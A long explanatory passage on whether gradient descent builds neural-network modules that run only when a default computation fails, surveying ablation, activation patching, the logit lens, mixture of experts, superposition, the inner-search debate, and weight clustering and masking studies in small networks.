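# Whether gradient descent produces modules that trained neural networks use only when needed

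## What it would mean for a network to use a part of itself only when needed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo. A neuron, the basic unit, multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next, until the last layer produces the output, such as a score for "cat" or a probability for each possible next word.

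Training starts with random weights and a formula, called the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on an example. Calculus shows whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats this many times on fresh examples. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but the network's internal organisation results from these small steps, and researchers have to discover it afterwards by experiment.

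One kind of organisation researchers look for is common in ordinary software. A quick default handles most inputs, and a separate part runs only when the default falls short. Programmers write this with an if-statement, which a standard network doesn't have. Whether gradient descent builds an equivalent anyway is an empirical question, but we first need to state it precisely enough for an experiment to answer.

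### The anatomy of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then takes the current vector at a token's position, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits become probabilities for the next token.

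Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers (often called MLPs). An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the scores, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, applies the bend, and shrinks the result back to the original size.

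*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with four pairs of these layers and about 67 million weights. The model's residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each attention layer has six heads, and each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons.

Each head's output is added to the residual stream, so a head that outputs zero leaves the stream unchanged. The stream is also wide enough for different heads to write into separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the space of possible vectors, without interfering with one another. A "part" of a transformer therefore need not be a distinct block of neurons.

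### Every weight runs on every input

According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), running a transformer on one token takes roughly 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the N weights outside the embedding tables, plus a usually smaller term that grows with the length of the text. The number of operations does not depend on how hard the token is. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which may contain millions of lines but run only a handful at any moment.

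So a part of a standard network that is "not used" still runs but has no effect on the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The part's weights may respond only to directions that are absent from the current vector, so the multiplication gives zero. Or the sum going into a ReLU neuron may be negative, so the neuron outputs zero and changes nothing downstream. Many language models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, which give values near zero more often than exactly zero, so an unused part may still have a slight effect.

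Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this into a definition. A piece of the weights is causally unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it (remove it, wholly or partly) without changing the output. The definition also requires that any combination of the unimportant pieces be removable. Without this requirement, two pieces that push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts could count as unimportant because removing both changes nothing. That would be odd, since removing either one alone changes the output.

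A standard network takes just as long to run when some of its weights are idle, so if gradient descent favours idle weights, the reason must be something other than shorter running time.

### Four questions, and an example that passes two

Whether a trained network has a part that it uses only when needed comes down to four questions:

1. *Is the part separable?* A researcher should be able to remove it with damage mainly to one function. A set of neurons, heads or weights, or a subspace, that meets this condition is a module.
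2. *Is its use conditional?* It should affect the output on some inputs and have almost no effect on the rest.
3. *Does the default's failure bring it in?* The default computation is what the network does on an input unless something overrides or supplements it. A part that comes into use because the default has failed or is insufficient is a fallback.
4. *Is it emergent?* It should have arisen in training although nobody designed the architecture or the loss to produce it.

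Conditional use is easy to mistake for a fallback, as a small invented network shows. The network sorts photos of cats and dogs. Its default computation scores the shape of the ears, with a positive score for cat and a negative one for dog. A second part measures the light reflected from the eyes and outputs ReLU(e − 10 + 10n), where e is the strength of the reflection and n is 1 in a dark photo and 0 in a bright one. The network adds this output to the ear score, but the output doesn't depend on the ear score. For a cat photo with e = 3, the second part computes 3 − 10 = −7 if the photo is bright, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the photo is dark, it outputs 3.

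| Photo of a cat | Default score | Part switched on by darkness | Total | Part switched on by a weak default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, sharp | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bright, blurred | −1 | 0 | −1 (wrong) | 3 | 2 |
| Dark, blurred | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dark, sharp | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

If the part that darkness switches on is deleted, both bright photos keep their scores, but the network labels the dark, blurred cat a dog. The part is therefore separable, and the network uses it conditionally. The condition is darkness, whether or not the default is wrong. The part adds 3 on the sharp photo taken in the dark, where the default is right, and stays at zero on the blurred photo taken in daylight, where the default is wrong. It still resembles a fallback, because ears are hard to make out in the dark and so the part tends to come on when the default is wrong.

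The last two columns show a real fallback. The formula is the same except that n is replaced by u, which is 1 when the default score lies between −2 and 2. A researcher whose test set held only sharp daylight photos and blurred night ones could not tell the two networks apart. Telling them apart requires photos in which darkness and failure don't coincide, or an intervention. If the researcher overwrites the default score of the bright, sharp photo with −1 and leaves the pixels unchanged, the second part's value goes from 0 to 3 in the fallback network but stays at 0 in the other.

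Even the fallback has no access to the right answer. It responds to a sign of trouble, a score near zero, and a confidently wrong default score of −4 would leave it off. A fallback in a trained network would have to depend on some such internal sign too, so a convincing case for one should identify the sign as well as the part. (Neither invented network is emergent, of course, as both were written by hand.)

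### The basic tests

Ablating a part of a network means replacing its output, because the later layers still need a number there. Researchers substitute zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice affects the results a good deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input, while spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives the later layers false information or puts them in a state that never came up in training.

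To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median head or feed-forward layer, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, and 33.0% of the damage that the average did. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation was therefore spoofing. A part that adds the same vector on every input carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could make it look indispensable on every input. Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because later components sometimes make up for its loss.

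In a **double dissociation**, removing part A harms task A and spares task B, while removing part B does the reverse, so the two tasks seem to depend on separate machinery. Neuroscientists treat this as the gold standard for modularity, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026). The paper applies the test to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained on eleven cognitive tasks. It compares two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

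In networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, removing sets of neurons produced no double dissociation (an index of 0.00). Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. Searching for subspaces instead raised it to 0.37 with a rotation of the axes and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. A finding of "no modules" may therefore mean only that researchers divided the network in the wrong way.

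The method has its own weaknesses. Saha and colleagues trained their rotations and maps to find subspaces that would each suffice for one task, so the separation is partly a product of that search, although they did check it by ablation on held-out data. For their vision and language models, they relied on a retrieval test of which examples lie close together in each subspace. This shows where information is located, but not what fails when it is removed. Plaut and Shallice also showed in 1993 that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in a network with no separate modules, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recounts. Even a clean double dissociation would not show whether either part is unused on some inputs, or whether a failure brings it into use.

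**Activation patching** replaces a component's output with the output it gave on a second, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre sentence and save its internal values. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one component's output with the saved one, and measure how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Both sentences are English statements about a landmark's location, so a shift suggests that the component deals with *which* landmark it is.

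Copying a component's values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying its clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ when either of two components is enough for the right answer. Corrupting one leaves the answer intact because the other still works, but restoring either brings the answer back. A default component and its backup can behave this way, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time may miss both.

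Patching and ablation can also disagree even when both are done correctly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealised network in which contributions add. A patch measures the difference between a part's contributions on two inputs, while an ablation measures the size of its contribution on one. Suppose two parts each contribute +1.5 on input A and −0.5 on input B, nothing else contributes, and the sign of the total decides the answer. The totals are 3 on A and −1 on B. Copying either part's value from A into B gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and flips the answer, so patching makes each part look decisive. Deleting either part leaves 1.5 on A or −0.5 on B, which doesn't change either answer, so ablation makes the same part look dispensable.

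Of the tests so far, patching comes closest to showing whether failure is the trigger, because it lets a researcher change the default's result while keeping the input fixed, as in the cat example. But its results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, and the researcher has to know where in the network the default's result is.

The logit lens is a way to look for that result in transformers using little compute. It applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. Comparing it with the final output shows whether the later layers kept an early answer or replaced it.

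The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. This happens partly because layers can represent the same thing differently, so an unembedding fitted to the last layer misreads earlier ones. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer. But even a perfect reading would show only that a researcher can extract an early answer from the residual stream. It would take an intervention to find out whether the later layers respond to that answer, and to its being poor.

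### Conditional computation by design

Engineers have built networks that skip parts of themselves. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) defines conditional computation as activating only some of a network's units, depending on the input. Its main attraction is speed.

The best-known version is the mixture of experts, which replaces one large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router, a small trained component that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the computer never multiplies by the weights of the rest. This makes use conditional, but the experts are not fallbacks, because the router picks them from the token's current vector before any of them has produced an answer that could fall short. The design also doesn't guarantee that each expert has a function of its own. *Component-Level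 Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) leaves it unclear whether the localised damage from removing experts reflects functional modules or partly the routing.

Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced for recurrent networks in 2016, varies the amount of computation instead. The network learns during training how many steps to run on each input. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to translation models that can stop after any layer of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation. On German-to-English translation, these models matched the accuracy of a well-tuned standard model while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers.

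In one variant, the model stops as soon as the probability of its top candidate passes a threshold. The later layers are a fallback by design, because they run only when that probability is still too low. This design required a separate output classifier after every layer, a loss that scored all of those classifiers, and thresholds tuned on held-out data. A standard transformer has none of these. Its loss depends only on the last layer's output, and its later layers run regardless of what the earlier ones produce.

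## Reasons to expect, or not to expect, such parts from gradient descent

A search procedure is one part that gradient descent might build on its own. A heuristic maps a familiar situation directly to a response, while search computes a plan for the problem at hand. A network with both could use heuristics for routine inputs and search only when no heuristic applied.

### Search or a bundle of heuristics

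Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that varied environments favour internal search. Suppose training has a total effort P, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If f(x) of that effort goes into a search procedure that contributes x in every situation, the rest must be divided among N ready-made responses, so each situation gets x + (P − f(x))/N. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while x stays the same.

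They also argued that a training process biased towards short programs might find a general maze solver, because a program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. They noted that a bias towards fast programs would make this less likely.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejected the compression argument for modern networks. Gradient descent tunes a computation whose size is already fixed, whereas human programmers look for short programs and often let them run for a long time. Vendrov gave the example of a computation limited to 50 serial steps of 100 million multiply-adds each, with 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Search uses steps and memory that the network could have used for better heuristics, so Vendrov thought a diffuse bundle of heuristics was more likely. He allowed an exception for tasks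 with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that critics were picturing an inefficient kind of search, which generates whole plans and discards most of them. People planning a trip to the shops start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and ignore the rest until later. Setting constraints aside in this way produces useful heuristics for a very wide range of problems. Search is also recursive, so the same procedure that plans a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can plan the shorter routes within it, through places like Sacramento. One procedure that accepts any goal is more compact than many procedures with fixed goals, so Wentworth thought a reusable search module was fairly likely.

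In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the argument from general-purpose heuristic generators strong and reported shifting substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*, a classic route-finding method. Vendrov still had two objections. The first was that recursion helps only recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly, and transformers don't do that within a pass. The second was that gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours small weights, which needn't amount to a short program.

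Wentworth argued for compactness on the grounds that a policy needing fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to hit it. Vendrov answered that large models should then shrink 10- to 100-fold without losing much performance, but that in practice they shrank perhaps twofold. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be a very big target. The free directions also needn't line up with individual weights that someone could delete.

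Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates, and Wentworth meant anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan. A planner that weighs a few dozen options and otherwise relies on analogy barely searches in Vendrov's sense but is a central example of search in Wentworth's.

To repeat a step within one pass, a feed-forward network needs a copy of that step in several layers, and those copies use up capacity. Gradient descent may therefore be more likely to produce heuristics with fragments of search mixed into them than a search module that a researcher could remove. If so, a language model should use different circuits to choose chess and Go moves, even though one tree-search algorithm could handle both games. If the model had a general search module, we would expect those circuits to share a large component.

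Even if Wentworth is right, the argument is only a reason to expect the module to exist. It is equally consistent with a search procedure that contributes to every answer, so it is no reason to expect the network to leave the module idle.

### What a network gains by leaving a part idle

A standard network runs no faster when one of its parts is idle. Weight decay also works against a rarely used part, because it penalizes the part's weights at every training step, while the part reduces the loss only on the inputs that need it. But a small penalty for each step an agent takes, such as each move in Sokoban, gives the agent a reason to stop deliberating when deliberation won't help. Within a single pass, the pressure to keep a part inactive has to come from interference between parts or from a shortage of neurons.

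The capacity argument combines the two. Superposition means storing more features or small circuits than there are neurons, by letting them overlap. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, showed how to pack many small networks into a large one, provided that only a few of them have work to do on any given input. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrected the calculation of how errors grow over several layers. With D neurons per layer in the large network, d in each small circuit and at most z circuits active at once, the number that fit is roughly

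T ≈ D² / (z²d²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Take D = 1,000 and d = 4. If every circuit had its own neurons, there would be room for 250. With overlap and one circuit active at a time, the formula gives 62,500. With five active it gives 2,500, and with sixteen about 244, at which point overlapping gains nothing. A network short of neurons would therefore do well to keep most of its circuits off.

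Keeping idle circuits off requires a mechanism, because their weights are still present. Active circuits leak signal into the neurons they share with idle ones. If the idle circuits process this leakage, it returns to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. The construction therefore needs each idle circuit to output exactly zero when its input is small.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested this with hand-written weights, using circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector. Plain rotations didn't work, since rotating a small noisy vector gives another small noisy vector. Each circuit needed an "on-indicator", a number that a pair of ReLUs sets to 0 when it is below 0.25 and to 1 when it is above 0.75. When the indicator is 0, the circuit outputs nothing. The indicator is effectively a gate, added to suppress noise rather than to reduce running time.

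It's much less clear that real networks are under this pressure. At D = 1,000 and d = 4, the hand-written network was already hard to keep stable with about 500 circuits, far short of 62,500. *Rotations in Superposition* also mentions very early results on GPT-2 small, in which the model rarely seemed to have more independent circuit pieces than a layer has neurons. Related facts may instead share neurons. For example, every lookup that ends in "Paris" could use the same ones.

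A construction shows that weights can implement such a circuit, but gradient descent may never find those weights. Bushnaq and Mendel said they didn't know whether real data is sparse in the way that would favor such circuits. The theoretical constructions generally rely on nearly all weights being close to zero. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a toy model, although noisy inputs seem to push small networks back towards sparse ones.

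Even in its strongest form, the capacity argument supports only the claim that networks use circuits conditionally. In the rotation test, the input specified which circuits were on, and no default had to fail first.

### Learning concentrates on the default's failures

The training signal seems to be a more direct way to get a fallback, because gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Language models and most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to each of the network's raw output scores is the predicted probability minus the target. The target for the right answer is 1, so a probability of 0.99 is off by 0.01, and one of 0.2 is off by 0.8.

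Suppose a default computation handles 95% of inputs with an error of 0.01 and fails on the other 5% with an error of 0.8. The easy inputs contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 to the average error, and the hard ones 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The hard inputs therefore supply 0.04 / 0.0495, or about 81%, of the total. At the start of training, when the errors were about equal everywhere, they supplied 5%. (How much reaches a particular weight also depends on how strongly that weight affects each output.)

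*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models training with the same arithmetic: each skill's share of the learning is its frequency times its remaining error. In a simulation of two skills with a 95% to 5% split, the result depended on the optimiser. Under SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, learning of the rare skill sped up sharply once the common one had been learned. Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill was learned slowly throughout, at a rate unaffected by the common one. As the easy inputs' errors shrink, the hard inputs' share of the signal rises, but their own signal gets no bigger. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, fell between SignGD and plain gradient descent.

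So later learning does tend to focus on inputs where the default fails, but the part that learns from those failures doesn't have to switch off elsewhere. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network's score is the log-odds of the right one. The errors above correspond to scores of about 4.6 on easy inputs and −1.4 on hard ones. A new part that runs on every input, raising the score by 3 on hard inputs and lowering it by 1 on easy ones, would reduce the average loss from 0.090 to 0.035 without a gate. Further training would tend to reduce the harm on easy inputs, but a gate is only one way to remove it. The part could also change so that it raises the scores on easy inputs too, which would reduce the loss further.

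Real networks learn something like a default first and corrections later. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two-way classification tasks and measured how much of their success a linear classifier, a single weighted sum of the inputs, could explain. Early in training, the linear classifier explained nearly all of it. On one task with small photos, it accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the end of this first phase, compared with 31% for an equally informative random classifier. The networks retained what the linear classifier explained even after training long enough to fit every example. Because this method compares only predictions, it can't show whether the early classifier survives as a separate part. Nakkiran and colleagues neither looked for a gate nor found one.

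The same shrinking errors can also prevent a backup from forming. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden neurons trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the data were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although both were informative. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam didn't change this. Once the network could classify the points correctly by their horizontal coordinate, almost no error remained for it to learn anything else from.

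The paper proves a version of this for very wide networks with two coupled features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. A network may therefore never develop a backup method if its first method works throughout training.

### Pathways that compete to learn

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies this kind of competition in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. The neurons are linear, but gates switch pathways on or off for each input, and the researchers specify the gates along with the data. In the main task, a network must be able to send information from any of M input channels to any of M output channels, which makes M² routes. The network can reach zero error either by giving each route its own pathway or by running them all through a shared hidden layer.

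Shared weights learn faster because every route that passes through them helps to train them. If P routes share a hidden layer in a network with M channels, the layer's learning speed includes a factor of P/M². With ten channels, this factor is 1/100 for a dedicated pathway and 1 for a fully shared one. Pathways in the same network learn to reduce the same error, so the ones that share most come to dominate. This effect depends on small initial weights; large ones gave separate representations for each channel. The advantage of sharing counts against specialised parts, since a part that is on for 5% of inputs learns only from those inputs. It can still learn to reduce whatever error the faster pathways leave.

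In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied networks that have to learn their own gates. They trained ordinary ReLU networks to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The course of learning matched that of a gated network with four pathways. One pathway was always on and learned the average answer, and the other three learned the remainder.

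That is close to a default with corrections, and no one designed it, but none of the neurons was specific to one context. Each correcting pathway was on in two of the three contexts and produced errors there that other pathways had to cancel, so removing one would disrupt that cancellation rather than delete a single function. A network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly, and Jarvis and colleagues proved that the overlapping arrangement was the fastest available to a single ReLU layer on this task. The corrections became less conditional as contexts were added, because each correcting pathway was still off in only one of them. It was on 75% of the time with four contexts and 80% with five. The context label in the input switched on the correcting pathways, whether or not the always-on pathway had got the answer wrong.

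In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), gradient descent produced specialised modules, but the researchers had built in the gates that switch between them. The network adds up the outputs of several weight matrices, each multiplied by an adjustable gate, and gradient descent trains the matrices and gates together. The gates change faster than the weights, and penalties keep them bounded and discourage negative values. Tasks arrive in long blocks without task labels. Each matrix came to specialise in one task, and when the task changed, adjusting the gates alone could reactivate the matrix for the new task. Without the faster gates and the penalties, the network overwrote its matrices at every task change.

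In that network, failure does bring in the other module, because the gates change in response to the size of the error. But each change is a training step, and computing the error requires the right answer. A network that has finished training takes no more training steps and isn't given the right answer, so failure can't bring in another module this way.

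## Small networks: clusters of weights, masks and lesions

Small networks are the easiest place to check what gradient descent builds. Researchers choose the tasks, so they know in advance which functions a module might have, and the networks are small enough to test weight by weight. Some researchers group neurons by how strongly they connect. Others search for a small set of weights that can perform one function alone, or damage part of a network and see which tasks it then performs worse. These methods can give different results for the same network because each divides it differently.

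### Clusters of weights

If a network has modules, they may show up in its wiring, as groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measures this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. It treats the network as a graph in which a line joins each pair of connected neurons. The line's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so strong negative connections count as much as strong positive ones. For a division into clusters X₁ to Xₖ,

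n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

W(X, rest) is the total weight of the lines that leave cluster X. The volume, vol(X), adds up the weights of the lines at each neuron in the cluster, so a line inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. Suppose the lines inside a cluster weigh 6 in total and the lines leaving it weigh 4. Its volume is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, and it adds 4/16 = 0.25 to the n-cut. Four such clusters would have an n-cut of 1, and four with no connections between them would have an n-cut of 0. Four equal clusters picked at random in an evenly connected network would have an n-cut of about 3, since three quarters of each neuron's connections would lead to other clusters.

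The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10). They then pruned the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero over a second phase of training, and used a standard algorithm to find four clusters with a low n-cut. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. A pruned network might have a lower n-cut just because it has few connections, so the fairer comparison is with 320 copies of the same network in which the researchers had shuffled each layer's weights.

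| Images | Dropout in training | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

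Dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training to reduce overfitting, made the clusters clearer on all three datasets. Without it, half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all of their own shuffles. Even the best average in the table, 1.73, indicates only modest clustering. Dividing it by four shows that about 43% of the connection weight at a typical cluster's neurons leads out of the cluster. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

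Running the optimiser is not enough to produce the clusters. Networks trained on random pixels with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clustered than their shuffles. When the researchers cut the random dataset to 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised it, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffles. Before pruning, though, these networks were no more clustered than untrained ones, so the clusters required both learning and pruning. It's hard to say what separate functions a network could have for memorising random labels, which suggests that a low n-cut can arise without them.

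Later work looked for those functions directly. The doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* tested clusters for importance (how much the network's performance depends on them) and coherence (how consistently their neurons respond to the same input features). Only some clusters passed. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) reported in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialised, including networks at the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photos.

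Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took a much less favourable view in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They measured the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside clusters. In a CIFAR-10 network divided into two clusters, this share was about 0.6, against 0.5 for a random division, and they called the clusters highly enmeshed. The two conclusions are compatible, because a network can be far more clustered than its shuffled copies and still have 40% of its squared weight running between clusters. The absolute share matters more to somebody who wants to study or remove one part on its own.

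Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded weights inside four preset clusters. A small transformer trained with this term learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) with every component fully separated into clusters. To see what each cluster did, they switched off all the others, and then switched off that cluster alone. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters also specialised by class in the network trained without the term. In Gemma, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the term. The term also made Gemma less accurate.

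Without the extra term, the set of weights needed to recognise a CIFAR-10 class was on average 61% larger. The term penalised less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing those connections can't account for the difference, and the network must have reorganised the computation. The term also reduced redundancy in GPT-2 small. For many examples, three or four clusters in the ordinary fine-tuned model could each predict the right answer alone, but usually only one or two could in the clustered model. Penalising such connections can therefore make a computation more compact without giving each cluster a recognisable function.

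Neither wiring measure uses the inputs. The weights are the same for every image, so a cluster of weights could be active on every image or on very few. Researchers have to run the network to find out which, as they do when they group a language model's neurons by which ones fire together.

### Masks that isolate one function

Masking starts with a function and looks for the weights that perform it, the reverse of weight clustering. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then used examples of a single sub-function to train a mask, which is a set of on-off switches, one per weight. A penalty for each switch left on pushed the mask towards keeping only the few weights that the sub-function needed.

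Comparing masks can test separately for specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if different functions need different weights. It reuses a function if it performs that function in two places with the same weights. For example, a network that has to add two separate pairs of numbers could use one adder for both sums. Csordás and colleagues found that common networks tended to specialise but failed to reuse functions, learning the same operation more than once.

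The lack of reuse counts against a general-purpose fallback in particular, because such a module would have to perform the same function on every kind of input that needs it. If gradient descent learns addition twice when the numbers arrive in two places, it may also learn a separate correction for each kind of failure. A researcher could still find modules in such a network, but their functions would be narrower than a programmer would choose, such as "add the first pair".

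In *Break It Down* (2023), Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick used masks to look for subroutines in neural networks. Some of their image tasks combined two relations, such as whether shapes touch and whether one lies inside another. They trained a mask on one subroutine, removed the subnetwork the mask picked out, and tested the rest of the network. In both vision and language models, the removal often damaged that subroutine and left the other working.

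The removal step is important because a mask search can find functions that training never put there. Golechha and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Wortsman and colleagues took a network with random, fixed weights and found, for each task, a subnetwork that performed well. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. Finding a subnetwork that performs a function is therefore weak evidence that the original network used those weights for it. The evidence is much stronger if removing those weights from the intact network destroys that function and spares others.

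In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) built masks without training them. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and learned five calculations on a pair of binary numbers, including a + b, a² and a(a + b). They silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each calculation's output changed. For each calculation, they then kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that affected it most and silenced the rest. Across 30 separately trained networks, the remaining subnetwork kept much of its accuracy on its own calculation and lost accuracy on the others.

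This procedure is less likely to create the function it finds, because it doesn't search for a combination of weights that works. But if two weights can each do the same job, silencing either one changes little, so testing weights one at a time may make both look unimportant. Keeping a set of weights tests only whether that set is sufficient, since the full network may have another way to do the calculation.

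These subnetworks are fairly separable, but the network doesn't use them conditionally. For every pair of numbers, it has to give all five answers at once, in separate blocks of the output, so it uses the weights for a² and for a + b on every input.

### Lesions in networks that learn many tasks

When tasks arrive one at a time, a network can use each module only for the tasks that need it. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks borrowed from experiments on people and animals, and included a label for the current task in the input. In networks with rectifying activation functions such as the ReLU, groups of neurons specialised in particular tasks, and lesions to these groups impaired some tasks more than others. The researchers found no clear groups in tanh networks.

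They identified the groups from how much each neuron's activity varies between trials of each task. For tasks A and B, a neuron's fractional task variance is

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

The measure runs from +1, for a neuron that varies only in task A, to −1, for one that varies only in task B. When Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 neurons, they counted a neuron as specialised if its value was beyond ±0.5, meaning the neuron varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. With softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, 74% of neurons were specialised for either the opposite-direction task or the stronger-stimulus task, compared with 30% with tanh.

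A neuron near +1 comes close to conditional use, since it carries almost no information about the trial while task B is running. One plausible reason softplus favours this is that its output is almost zero whenever the sum of the neuron's inputs is strongly negative, so the task label can silence the neuron. In either case, the label selects the neurons. The network doesn't first try the task with a default set of neurons and then recruit others if the result is poor.

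#### Three ways to divide the same activity

The subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks belong to a hierarchy of three levels of modularity, each allowing more ways to divide the activity than the one before:

- **Unit level:** each function has its own set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** each function has its own subspace after a rotation of the axes, which keeps lengths and angles unchanged.
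- **Linear:** each function has its own subspace after a reversible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit.

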